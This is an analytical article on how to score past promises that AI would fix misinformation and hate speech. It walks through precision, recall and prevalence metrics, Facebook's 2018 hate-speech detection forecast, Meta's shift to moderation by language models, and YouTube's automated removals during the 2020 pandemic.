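# The track record of claims that AI would solve society's epistemic problems

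## How to score a promise that AI will fix a problem of public knowledge

Since about 2016, technology companies, researchers and journalists have predicted that artificial intelligence would fix various epistemic problems, meaning problems in how people or institutions find out, check and share what is true. Misinformation is the best-known example. Others are online abuse, which can drive people out of public discussion, and the slowness of checking facts by hand. Much work went into making these predictions come true. Horne counted more than 58,000 papers between 2016 and the start of 2023 that used the phrase "fake news detection", many of them reporting high accuracy, in *Is Automated Content Moderation Going to Solve Our Misinformation Problems?* Some of the promised dates have now arrived, so we can compare what people promised with what happened.

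Most of the early promises concerned classifiers, which are programs trained on labelled examples to sort items into categories, such as "hate speech" and "not hate speech". Newer promises mostly concern large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, which are trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. An LLM can also classify a post if it is given a rule and asked whether the post breaks it, so much of the same arithmetic applies to both.

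The record matters now because companies and researchers are making new promises. In March 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, described in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* a move to "AI-first enforcement" wherever new systems consistently beat the existing ones in tests. *Design Sketches* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes tools that would add context to misleading content on any site and automatically highlight sentences that persuade but mislead. Forethought's *AI for Epistemics* (2026) argues that AI could leave public understanding much better or much worse than it has ever been, and that early choices could compound because people with good reasoning tools can better choose the next ones. Other researchers want AI systems to supervise other AI systems, which often means searching a mass of output for the few bad items, roughly as content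 moderation already does.

### What the numbers measure

Suppose a platform carries a million posts, of which 1,000 are hateful. The base rate, the share of examined items that the system is meant to find, is then 0.1%. A classifier checks every post. Its recall, the share of rule-breaking items it catches, is 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of innocent items it flags, is 1%.

The classifier catches 900 of the 1,000 hateful posts. It also wrongly flags 1% of the platform's 999,000 innocent posts, or 9,990. Of the 10,890 posts it flags, only 900 are hateful. Precision, the share of flagged or removed items that break the rule, is 900 divided by 10,890, or about 8%.

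In general, for a base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* gives a medical example in which a test for a one-in-a-thousand disease produces ten false alarms for every real case. The same classifier can therefore have very different precision at different base rates. This classifier has 99% precision on a test set in which half the posts are hateful. On the real platform, its precision would be only 47% even if its false positive rate were ten times lower.

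Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, hides the problem. The classifier in the example is 99% accurate, but a program that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate. Google advises developers to avoid the measure when one category is much rarer than the other. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, nevertheless requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, point out that the Act doesn't define the word, so a company could pick whichever metric makes it look best. They recommend precision and recall instead, because false positives interfere with free expression and false negatives leave discriminatory content up.

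Whether a classifier with 8% precision is useful depends on what the platform does with the flagged posts. If it sends them to human reviewers, they read about 11,000 posts instead of a million and still see 90% of the hateful ones. If it deletes them automatically, it removes about eleven innocent posts for each hateful one. A platform can also require more certainty before it acts, which generally raises precision and lowers recall. Rosen, then Facebook's vice-president of integrity, wrote in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) that the company set a high threshold for automatic removal. When it was less certain about a post, it limited the post's reach or sent it for review.

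Recall is harder to measure than precision, since somebody has to estimate how much the system missed. A random sample of 1,000 posts from the imaginary platform would contain, on average, one hateful post, so a decent estimate requires paying people to label an enormous number of posts that aren't hateful. Wei and colleagues show that a cheaper method works, in which a classifier groups posts by how likely they are to be hateful and people label a sample from each group. To measure precision, reviewers only need to re-examine content the platform has already acted on. Even so, Meta began publishing precision only in late 2025.

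Meta's figures show how much the choice of denominator matters. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals in one quarter of 2025 at less than 0.1% of all content people produced on Facebook and Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision by mid-2026 at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, meaning that about eight or nine of every hundred enforcement actions were mistakes. The periods differ, but the figures are compatible because the first divides errors by all content, nearly all of which breaks no rules, and the second divides them by the content Meta acted on. Someone whose post was removed will probably care more about the second.

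Platforms have favoured two other measures, one of which is prevalence, the share of content views that are views of rule-breaking content. Facebook (2019) compared it to the concentration of a pollutant in air. The company samples views and has people label what was on the screen, so a post with a million views counts a million times as much as a post with one. Prevalence therefore captures harm from posts that the system missed or caught too late. In 2021 Rosen put the prevalence of hate speech at about five views in every 10,000.

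The proactive rate is the share of actioned content that the platform found before a user reported it. It is easy to mistake for recall. If the platform in the example removes only 100 of its 1,000 hateful posts, and found 97 of those before users reported them, its proactive rate is 97% but its recall is 10%. Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech rose from 23.6% to over 97%, and Rosen conceded that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing". The rate can also jump for reasons unrelated to detection. Meta's *Proactive rate* describes spammers who post one malicious link ten million times. If the company finds the link before any user reports it, the rate rises, then falls again when the attack ends.

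### Four questions for every case

A tool can do well by one of these measures and still leave the original problem where it was. Four questions keep the different kinds of success apart:

1. Did the tool perform as promised in tests?
2. Did it perform in use?
3. Did what people see or believe improve?
4. Did the tool and its funding last?

Two of the questions are about whether a product works at all. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that scholars and policymakers, including critics, skip this step surprisingly often and debate whether a system is fair or too powerful while assuming that it does its job.

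Horne explains that a standard accuracy score carries over to real use only if real inputs resemble the test data. A detector trained on American news may do worse on British news, and one trained around a particular event may fail on the next. Developers also often leave out items whose correct label is uncertain, which makes the test easier than real use. All of these scores depend on the choice of ground truth, the answer treated as correct when a system is trained or scored. Ground truth may be simple to establish for a quotation, but for hatefulness or credibility it is a judgement on which people disagree.

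Evidence from real use can also be misleading, because companies usually collect it for some purpose other than evaluation. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses self-driving cars as an example. California required companies testing these cars to report the miles driven and any "disengagements", occasions when the self-driving system stopped being in control. Those reports are useful for monitoring but a poor way to rank companies, since one may test on easy roads and another on hard ones. Raw counts are even worse, because a system that drives more miles has more chances to fail. The same caution applies to moderation, where a rise in removals of hate speech could mean better detection, more hate speech or a broader rule.

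Most of the promises were about what people see or believe, which is the hardest outcome to observe. Facebook (2018) defined total impact as the number of views of violating content multiplied by the impact of each view. Prevalence covers only the first factor, which is easier to measure than the second, so it is a proxy measure, reported in place of the outcome people care about. It is a much better proxy than the proactive rate, but it also depends on who labels the content. Measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent rise to better training for the reviewers who label the samples. The outcome also includes the effects of mistakes. Horne asks whether readers who see a warning on a credible article will trust the next warning, and says that researchers have not studied such effects thoroughly.

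A promise to fix a continuing problem is partly a promise to keep the fix running, so the score should also reflect whether the tool lasted. A shutdown doesn't prove that the technology failed, because a grant may have run out or something better may have replaced the tool.

Meta's latest claims show how to apply these questions. Meta says that in early tests one system caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. This is a strong answer to the question about tests, though nobody can calculate recall or precision without the starting figures. Another system cut user reports of high-profile impersonation by 80%, which is a good sign, but user reports are a proxy for the amount of impersonation. Meta also reports that, in actual use, the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08% between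 the end of 2025 and mid-2026, and it credits LLMs with closing gaps in enforcement. This looks like a real success on the outcome itself, but Meta had announced in March that AI tools would help measure prevalence in its next reports, so a change in measurement may account for some of the fall.

### How to score the forecast

Whether a tool works is a separate question from whether someone forecast it correctly. For example, a tool may be useful but arrive ten years later than predicted, while a forecaster who was cautious about a disappointing tool may have been right.

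Scoring a promise starts with its exact wording. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to grade old predictions and found that many could not be graded. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check, but a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is not, because nobody defined "reliable". "AI will solve misinformation" has the same problem. A vague forecast can still be scored fairly if every reasonable reading gives the same verdict. Otherwise, it is scored as too vague to test.

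Scoring should also take hedges into account. A speaker who called something possible did not promise it, and if a headline dropped the "possible", the forecast is the journalist's. Muehlhauser found that forecasters seldom gave probabilities and relied on words like "likely", which different people interpret very differently. Confidence therefore can't be graded finely, but a failed claim should still count more against its author if it was made flatly than if it came with stated doubts.

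A forecast stays open until its deadline passes, however well or badly things seem to be going. If the forecast gives a range, the deadline is the end of that range. In April 2018, Scientific American's *Can AI Really Solve Facebook's Problems?* reported Mark Zuckerberg's estimate that software to identify hate speech was five to ten years away, so that forecast stays open until April 2028. A forecast with no date deserves less credit because it can come true but can never quite fail.

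The definition of the target may also have changed since the promise was made. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* records that in 2020 Facebook stopped counting "cruel and insensitive" content as hate speech and revised its earlier figures to match. In 2023 the company stopped treating comments as user-reported merely because a user had reported the post above them, and the proactive rate rose for several kinds of violation. Meta disclosed both changes, and neither was necessarily meant to mislead. But a trend line that spans such a change mixes differences in performance and counting. A fair scorer has to use the definition the forecaster had in mind, or at least say where it changed.

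The last thing to score is the difficulty of the prediction, which is hard to measure. Anyone can build a good record by predicting the obvious. Where possible, scorers should compare the promised result with a simple alternative, such as human reviewers working without the tool or the continuation of an existing trend.

### Why a list of remembered failures misleads

A writer could easily fill a long article with AI projects that failed, or with ones that succeeded. Muehlhauser notes that arguments about long-range forecasting usually go this way, with each side listing the examples that suit it. Luu, who has reviewed futurists' predictions, observes that forecasters with poor records do the same, citing a few correct predictions to promote their next ones.

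Collecting only failures is unfair, and it can also lead to wrong conclusions about their causes. The political scientist Barbara Geddes explained why in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). Scholars who wanted to explain rapid economic growth had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, noticed that all five governments kept tight control of labour, and concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored developing countries on a four-point scale of repression and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Within East Asia, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Across the larger sample, which included slow-growing countries, it accounted for 7%, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. Many countries had repressed labour and stayed poor, which the earlier scholars could not have known because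 they had looked only at countries that grew.

Studying only failed AI projects can lead to the same mistake. Even if every failed project had an overconfident executive and a misleading statistic, we would have to check whether successful projects had them too before blaming either one. Raji and colleagues built their catalogue of malfunctions from a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies, selecting the 283 cases in which a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm. This is a sensible way to learn how systems break, but it can't show how often they break, because the sample excluded systems that worked.

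One remedy is to choose forecasters for a reason unrelated to their accuracy. For example, Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, had researchers grade the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who are famous for their stories rather than their forecasts. Asimov got about half right, including many that were far from obvious. Heinlein got about 35% right, and his correct predictions were less impressive. Karnofsky called the overall record "fine", but acknowledged that there is no clear benchmark and that others might read the record differently.

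The eight cases that follow were chosen less systematically. Each pairs a public hope for AI with later measurements. To avoid a list made up only of failures, they include work with encouraging published results, such as Community Notes (the system on X through which users add context to misleading posts) and chatbots that argue with people about false beliefs, as well as projects better known for their troubles. The eight are not a random sample, because nobody keeps a register of every promise made for AI since 2016 from which to draw one. The proportion of successes among them therefore can't be used to estimate the proportion among all such promises.

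## Facebook's forecast that AI would learn to detect hate speech

On 10 April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified before two US Senate committees. The hearing was mainly about privacy, after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on 87 million users, but Senator John Thune asked how Facebook distinguished hate speech from legitimate political argument. Zuckerberg's answer, transcribed in CNN's *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg Testifies Before Congress* (2018), included a forecast with dates, so it is easier to check than most promises about AI.

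Zuckerberg said Facebook had always enforced its rules reactively: users reported posts, and employees reviewed them and removed those that broke the rules. AI tools had begun to find some kinds of bad content before anyone reported them, but hate speech was among the hardest kinds to detect, because it required knowing what counts as a slur and whether a remark is hateful, in many languages. He was "optimistic that over a five- to 10-year period" Facebook would have AI tools that could grasp some of the linguistic nuances and "be more accurate in flagging things for our systems". Until the work was more automated, he said, there would be "a higher error rate than I'm happy with".

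The forecast period runs from April 2023 to April 2028. Zuckerberg's claim was quite modest. He was "optimistic" rather than certain, and the tools only had to grasp "some of" the nuances and flag posts more accurately than the tools of 2018. He didn't say that AI would remove hate speech on its own, or that users would see less of it. But he implied that more automation would mean fewer errors, which was a riskier claim.

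Journalists made the forecast bolder. Quartz reported the same day that Zuckerberg could see AI taking "a primary role" in detecting hate speech within five to ten years, and Scientific American described software that could identify verbal assaults automatically. Those versions are also worth checking, but if they proved wrong, that would count against the journalists.

### Matching known files and judging meaning

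Zuckerberg contrasted hate speech with terrorist propaganda, where he thought AI had already succeeded. He said AI systems flagged 99% of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda content "that we take down" before any human saw it.

Terrorist propaganda is easier to find than hate speech because much of it is copied. Once a person has judged a video, a company can store a digital fingerprint of the file and compare every new upload with it, using software that doesn't need to understand the video. Companies find known images of child abuse in the same way. This method can't catch new images, so in October 2018 Facebook announced a classifier meant to find them. Hateful remarks are mostly new sentences, so there is often no earlier copy to match. The same slur can also appear in an attack, in a victim's account of the attack and in a post condemning it. Rosen gave the last two as examples of posts that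 careless automatic removal would take down.

The 99% figure dates from November 2017. Reuters' *Facebook Claims Big Progress in Removing Pro-Terrorist Content* (2017) also reported that Facebook removed 83% of "terror content" within an hour of upload. According to a narrower trade-press account from the same week, once Facebook knew about an item, it removed 83% of copies uploaded afterwards within an hour. That is a good result for matching, but it doesn't measure how long a new video stayed up.

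On the day of the hearing, David Ibsen, director of the advocacy group Counter Extremism Project, objected in *99% Removed?* that nobody could independently verify the 99% figure. A year later, the group published *Zuckerberg's 99 Percent Myth*, which called the claim false and misleading, citing a whistleblower's complaint to the US financial regulator that put the real removal rate at 38%.

The 99% and 38% figures measure different things. As experts told The Washington Times (2018), the 99% is a share of what Facebook took down, so it is a proactive rate. According to Counter Extremism Project's *Whistleblower Finds Facebook Deceived Public on Claims of Extremist Content Removal*, the whistleblower followed a group of Facebook "Friends" for five months in 2018 and found that Facebook had removed 38% of the profiles that displayed symbols of terrorist groups. Results for one group of profiles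 can't tell us what share of all terrorist posts Facebook caught. They do suggest that Facebook was missing a lot, and the 99% isn't evidence against this because it doesn't count what Facebook missed.

The campaigners had a stronger case when they listed how executives had used the figure. Zuckerberg usually included the qualifier "that we take down". Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, told CNBC in March 2018 that "we take down 99% of ISIS or that kind of terrorist content" before it reached the platform. She presented a proactive rate (the share of removed content that Facebook found before users reported it) as recall (the share of all such content that it removed).

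Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of policy, wrote in April 2018 that the 99% figure included some material found by the company's own reviewers, so AI hadn't found all of it. Facebook also acted on 1.9 million pieces of terrorist content in the first quarter of that year, and found 640,000 of them with special tools for searching older posts. A post can therefore count as found proactively even if it has been on the site for a long time, as long as no user has reported it.

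### How 97% and 5% could both be true

Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech soon rose from about 24% to over 97%. AdExchanger reported that it reached 88.8% in the first quarter of 2020 and 95% in the second.

Prevalence, the share of content views that were of hate speech, also appeared to improve. Culliford's *Facebook estimates hate speech seen in 1 out of 1000 views* reported the first published figure, which was 10 to 11 views in every 10,000 in the third quarter of 2020. Facebook acted on 22.1 million pieces of hate speech that quarter. Within three quarters, prevalence had fallen to about 5 in 10,000. A reader in 2021 could reasonably have concluded from these figures that Zuckerberg's forecast had come true two years early.

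Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, then released tens of thousands of pages of internal research. A 2021 study quoted in CBS News' *Whistleblower* estimated that "we may action as little as 3-5% of hate" and about 0.6% of violence and incitement, "despite being the best in the world at it". In a September 2019 post described by Gizmodo Australia, an employee put the share of hate speech Facebook acted on at about 2%, and thought it would be very hard to get beyond 10–20% in the short to medium term without a major change in strategy. CNN (2021) reported from the documents that the share was low because there was too much material for human reviewers and because algorithms struggled to classify posts whose meaning depended on context.

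Facebook's published and internal figures can both be correct, but many readers took the leaks as proof that the company had lied. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A whistleblower's power*, a summary of the Washington Post's investigation, contrasted Zuckerberg's statement to Congress that Facebook removed 94% of the hate speech it found with the internal estimate that it removed less than 5% of all hate speech. An example with invented numbers shows how the two figures are compatible.

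Suppose people write 100,000 hateful posts in a month and the platform removes 5,000 of them, or 5%. If software found 4,850 of those before any user reported them, the proactive rate is 97%, however many views the other 95,000 posts get. The platform could raise that rate to 100% by ignoring every user report, although it would then remove only 4,850 posts.

Prevalence can also halve while the removal rate stays at 5%. Suppose the 95,000 remaining posts get 100 views each, or 9.5 million in total, and all content on the platform gets 10 billion views that month. Prevalence is then 0.095%. If the platform starts showing suspected hate speech lower in people's feeds, without removing any more posts, and each of these posts gets only 50 views, prevalence drops to 0.0475%.

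Rosen made much the same point in Facebook's reply to the leaks. He wrote that removal was only one of the company's tools, and that judging Facebook by removals alone was "the wrong way to look at" its work. Facebook could also limit the reach of doubtful posts, send them for review, or stop recommending groups and pages that often posted such material. Prevalence reflects the combined effect of all these measures.

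Rosen was right to measure exposure, because a hateful post that nobody sees does little harm. Halving exposure in under a year is a large improvement. He credited better and broader AI systems with "a significant portion" of the drop, though he didn't say how much came from removal, from demotion or from changes in what people posted. Facebook had also promised to have its metrics independently audited by the accounting firm EY.

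The proactive rate was always a poor guide to how much hate speech the software could find, and this defence doesn't change that. The 3–5% estimate doesn't settle the question either, because it measures how often Facebook acted, and a cautious company acts only when its software is confident. The software may have flagged far more hate speech at a lower level of confidence, which is enough for demotion. The share of all hate speech that the software flagged at that lower level would best test Zuckerberg's forecast about flagging, but neither the leaked estimates nor Rosen's reply included it.

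### Languages other than English

The leaked documents suggested that hate speech was spread very unevenly. If it had been spread evenly, a prevalence of 0.05% would have meant one hateful post every ten days for a person who looked at 200 posts a day.

Zuckerberg had told the Senate that most people on Facebook used it in languages other than English. Each extra language made the problem harder, because classifiers at the time needed labelled examples, and Facebook needed people who could label them. Fortune (2021) reported that extremist language had flourished in Afghanistan and Myanmar because Facebook lacked human or AI moderation in local languages, and that in Myanmar such language had been linked to atrocities against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The Washington Post's reporters described a test account in India that filled with violent anti-Muslim propaganda, and cited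 a 2020 internal summary showing that 84% of Facebook's effort against misinformation went to the United States. Although that figure doesn't cover hate speech, it does indicate the company's priorities. A Facebook spokeswoman, Dani Lever, replied that the company had made progress and had native speakers reviewing content in more than 70 languages.

A worldwide average can hide a severe problem in a small country. If a country accounts for 1% of a platform's views, and 2% of those views are of hate speech, it adds only 0.02 percentage points to the worldwide figure. The platform could report a worldwide prevalence of 0.05% while people in that country saw hate speech at forty times that rate, possibly when it was most likely to lead to violence.

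Newer systems may help here, because an LLM trained on text in many languages needs fewer labelled examples in each. When Meta announced its new AI moderation, it said the systems worked in the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before (Meta, 2026). It didn't say how accurate they were in each language, so they may work poorly in some.

### The January 2025 reversal

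Meta removed millions of pieces of content every day in December 2024, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). It estimated that one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes, not counting its campaigns against large-scale spam. At two million removals a day, the lowest number that "millions" allows, this would mean 200,000 to 400,000 mistakes daily.

In January 2025, Meta began to rely more on users to report less severe violations before it acted, though it kept scanning automatically for illegal and severe ones. It switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the confidence required for the remaining systems to remove a post, and sometimes required more than one review. The company also loosened its hate speech policy, dropping some restrictions on speech about immigration and gender, and renamed it "hateful conduct". In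 the same announcement, it ended its fact-checking contracts in the United States.

Mistakes in the United States fell by half within a few months, and by more than 75% according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Removals also fell sharply. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025) put hateful-conduct removals on Facebook and Instagram together at 3.4 million in the first quarter of 2025. Facebook alone had acted on more than six times as many pieces of hate speech in one quarter of 2020, though under stricter rules. Social Media Today noted that proactive detection of hateful conduct had also dropped significantly by the third quarter of 2025. That drop is weak evidence of how well the technology worked, since Meta had chosen to use it less.

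Social Media Today also said that a company that removes far less will naturally make fewer mistakes. Removing less does reduce the number of mistakes, but not necessarily the share of removals that are mistakes. Meta's higher thresholds probably lowered that share too.

Meta reported that prevalence stayed about the same in most areas in the first quarter of 2025, though one would expect fewer removals to expose people to more hate speech. The two exceptions it named were small rises in bullying and violent content, not hateful conduct. Many of the removals Meta stopped making may have been mistakes, or may have involved posts that hardly anyone saw. The change of rules could also produce this result. If 5 views in 10,000 are of hateful posts under the old rules, and the new rules allow the posts behind 2 of those views, measured prevalence drops to 3 in 10,000 even though people see the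 same posts. Meta's report doesn't separate these explanations.

Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Meta denies that its policies had such effects, and it disputed a similar charge about antisemitism in The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. Meta's prevalence figures and the campaigners' count could both be accurate, because Meta samples views and applies its own current rules, while the campaigners counted comments. But a fourfold increase is large enough that Meta's steady averages aren't completely reassuring.

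Zuckerberg's 2018 forecast referred to hate speech as Facebook defined it then. Meta's figures since January 2025 cover a narrower category, which makes the forecast harder to score.

### Language models replace human reviewers

While Meta was switching off some older classifiers, it was testing LLMs trained on its rules. In early 2025 it said the LLMs were beginning to outperform people "for select policy areas". It also used them to take posts out of reviewers' queues if the LLMs classified the posts, with very high confidence, as breaking no rule. This left reviewers more time for the doubtful cases.

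In March 2026, Meta announced a move to AI-first enforcement, which it said would take a few years and reduce its use of outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) named Accenture as one of these contractors.

The announcement included early test results on scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation, but none on hate speech. One system found 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught. Another cut views of advertisements with scams and other serious violations by 7%. Meta said the systems could interpret slang, emoji and regional code words, which is close to what Zuckerberg meant by nuance. The example in its account of the tests, however, was a fake sporting-goods shop, which the AI recognised by its low prices and suspicious web address.

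The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, cautiously welcomed the plan. Its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, wrote in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that it could reduce wrongful removals, spare reviewers some horrible material and improve moderation in neglected languages. They also warned that AI systems "still struggle with the nuances of sarcasm, humor and coded language", and urged Meta to publish test results from different cultures and conflict zones.

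In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that LLMs were handling about half of the cases that would otherwise have gone to human reviewers, and that Meta planned to raise the share to around 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) and The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarise the story. Older classifiers were already making many other decisions without human review.

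Meta defended the change with test results, saying that since March its LLMs had made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations. These figures are relative, and the baseline isn't clear from either summary. If reviewers got 10 in every 100 decisions wrong, the LLMs would get between 8 and 9 wrong. That gain is welcome but small, and the case for replacing people also depends on cost. The Financial Times reported expected savings of billions of dollars a year, though Meta disputes that money was the reason. One insider said the models still removed or hid harmless posts, and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. The models had also learnt from reviewers' past decisions, so they may have picked up some of the reviewers' habitual mistakes.

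Meta's precision figures are a partial check on the insider's complaint. Nightingale reported in The Post Millennial that Meta put precision at over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, with about 36.5 million and 16.2 million wrongful actions respectively. Meta's mid-2026 averages were around 91% and 92%, so precision rose slightly on Facebook and by several points on Instagram while LLMs were taking over much of the reviewing. We would expect it to have fallen if the models had been much worse than the people they replaced.

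The check is only partial because these averages cover every kind of violation. Precision for hate speech, where sarcasm and quotation cause the most trouble, could be much lower than the overall 91%. Averages also hide short failures. Meta disclosed that a bug had more than doubled false positives for a very brief period in late 2025.

A measure that counts enforcement actions gives the same weight to mistakenly deleting an account as to mistakenly removing a post, though losing an account is far worse. In July 2026, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta's AI was deleting people's accounts by mistake, and that the only way to appeal was often through more AI. Meta had said in March that people would keep making the final decision on such appeals.

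### How the forecast stands

The modest claim about detection has very probably come true. In 2018 most of the hate speech that Facebook removed came from user reports. By 2020 its systems were finding about 95% of the more than 22 million pieces it removed each quarter, so even Quartz's version of the claim, that AI would take a primary role in detection, was true of removals. Meta's LLMs now appear to match or slightly beat human reviewers across its policies as a whole. The claim that software can identify hate speech in general is harder to judge, because Meta doesn't report what share of all hate speech its systems find. Leaked estimates of the share Facebook acted on end in 2021, at under 5%.

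So far, Zuckerberg's forecast about errors has been less accurate. He expected more automation to bring the error rate down, but after more than six years of it Meta thought that 10–20% of its removals might be mistakes. The first big improvement came when the company switched some automated systems off and made others more cautious. He may still turn out to be right, since Meta reports that LLMs make fewer errors than people. But Meta hasn't published an error rate for 2018 to compare with, or a current one for hateful conduct alone.

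Exposure to hate speech on Facebook fell by half between 2020 and 2021, and AI was responsible for a good part of the fall. This success exceeded Zuckerberg's forecast. The trend since January 2025 is in dispute. In the first half of 2026, Meta again reported steady prevalence in most areas and again did not list hateful conduct among the exceptions, but its rules are now looser and it uses AI to help measure prevalence. If similar models both moderate posts and label the samples, they may miss the same hateful posts both times, making prevalence look lower than it is.

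The forecast's deadline is April 2028, but it would be hard for it to fail now. Zuckerberg deserves only a little credit, because a technology that was improving quickly was very likely to become "more accurate" within ten years. Meta could set itself a harder test before the deadline by publishing precision and recall for hateful conduct in each major language, under a fixed definition. Wei and colleagues' sampling method would make recall affordable to measure.

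## What happened when platforms sent their moderators home in 2020

In his 2018 forecast, Zuckerberg assumed that more automation would mean fewer mistakes. The COVID-19 pandemic tested that assumption. Facebook relied on more than 15,000 reviewers, most of them contractors, according to Michigan Public (2020), and YouTube on roughly 10,000. In mid-March 2020 Facebook sent its contractors home, where many couldn't do their usual work. In Facebook's *March 18 2020 press call transcript* (2020), Zuckerberg explained that people who review posts about suicide all day need breaks and mental health support, which Facebook couldn't guarantee in a contractor's home, and that some of the material was private.

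YouTube's software normally found suspicious videos and passed them to reviewers. In March, YouTube announced that its systems would remove some videos "without human review", and warned that some of those removed would not have broken any rules. Google conceded in *Actions to reduce the need for people to come into our offices* that the systems weren't always as accurate as people. YouTube's own figures confirmed these forecasts within five months.

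### Why 2020 was nearly an experiment

Companies usually automate a task when they think the software is ready, so software tends to look best where they use it most. In 2020, platforms automated moderation because the pandemic sent reviewers home, regardless of how good the software was. Since most of the rules also stayed the same, a sharp change between the first and second quarters is evidence of what the reviewers had been contributing.

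Other changes at the time make it hard to isolate the effect of sending moderators home. Zuckerberg reported surges in usage, and people under lockdown probably posted different things. Facebook began removing health claims that the World Health Organization had classified as harmful, and on a press call in May, Facebook (2020) said it was treating claims that a private individual had the virus as harassment. Its engineers also kept extending the moderation software, which matters a lot for the hate speech figures.

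Some human review also continued. Facebook moved its most sensitive work to full-time employees, and by mid-May most of its contract reviewers were working from home. The first quarter includes about two weeks after the contract reviewers had left their offices. Both facts make the comparison less clear and probably make the reviewers look less important than they were.

The companies also lost some of their best measurements. Facebook temporarily stopped labelling samples of posts so that its remaining reviewers could concentrate on removals, and it published no prevalence figures for nudity or graphic violence in the second quarter. YouTube, which has a similar measure, was short of people to label its samples for four weeks in March and April, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*.

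All this software predates the LLMs that Meta now uses, so its error rates are weak evidence about current systems. But any platform with more doubtful posts than its reviewers can check still faces the same choice.

### Removing too much or too little

Suppose software can't reliably classify 100 videos, 60 of which break the rules. Good reviewers could remove roughly those 60 and leave the other 40. Without reviewers or better software, the platform can remove all 100, including the 40 that break no rules, leave up all 100, including the 60 that do, or set a threshold in between and make some of both mistakes.

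YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company could have limited removals to what its remaining reviewers could handle, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up. Instead it decided to "cast a wider net", knowing that it would remove some innocent videos. For violent extremism and child safety, it accepted lower accuracy.

YouTube also tried to make the mistakes less harmful. It stopped issuing strikes, which can eventually close a channel, for videos no person had reviewed, unless it was very confident they broke the rules. It kept some unreviewed videos out of search results and recommendations, a milder measure than deleting them.

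According to the same post, reviewers in a normal quarter cleared "millions of videos" that the software had flagged, which suggests the flags were imprecise. Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020) puts removals in the second quarter of 2019 at about nine million. Even if the software had flagged all of those first, and reviewers had cleared only two million others, nearly a fifth of the flags would have been wrong.

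### YouTube's record quarter

YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June 2020, more than in any earlier quarter. Press figures for the first quarter differ. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives 5.6 million, while Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020) cites 6.1 million from Google's transparency report. Using the report's figure, removals rose by 87%, slightly less than the "more than double" that YouTube announced.

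Even 87% probably overstates the effect of automation, because first-quarter removals were unusually low, at about two million videos below normal (WARC, 2020). Second-quarter removals were only 27% higher than in the same months of 2019. Removals for violent extremism, where YouTube had chosen to accept more mistakes, rose much more steeply, from about 260,000 to 921,000 in one quarter. Hateful content made up only 0.7% of the total, so these figures are little evidence of how well the software identified hate speech.

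The table below compares the two quarters with a later one from Google's *Transparency Report*. The percentages and the last row are calculated from the published counts.

| | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 | A later quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million | 9.5 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 | 482,000 |
| Share of removals appealed | 2.7% | 2.9% | 5.1% |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 | 72,000 |
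| Share of appeals upheld | 25% | 50% | 15% |
| Reinstated per 1,000 removals | 7 | 14 | 8 |

### What appeals can and can't show

YouTube upheld half of the appeals in the second quarter, but the share of all its removals that were mistakes was probably much lower. Creators appealed against fewer than 3% of removals, and those who were sure that their video had broken no rules had more reason to appeal than spammers did.

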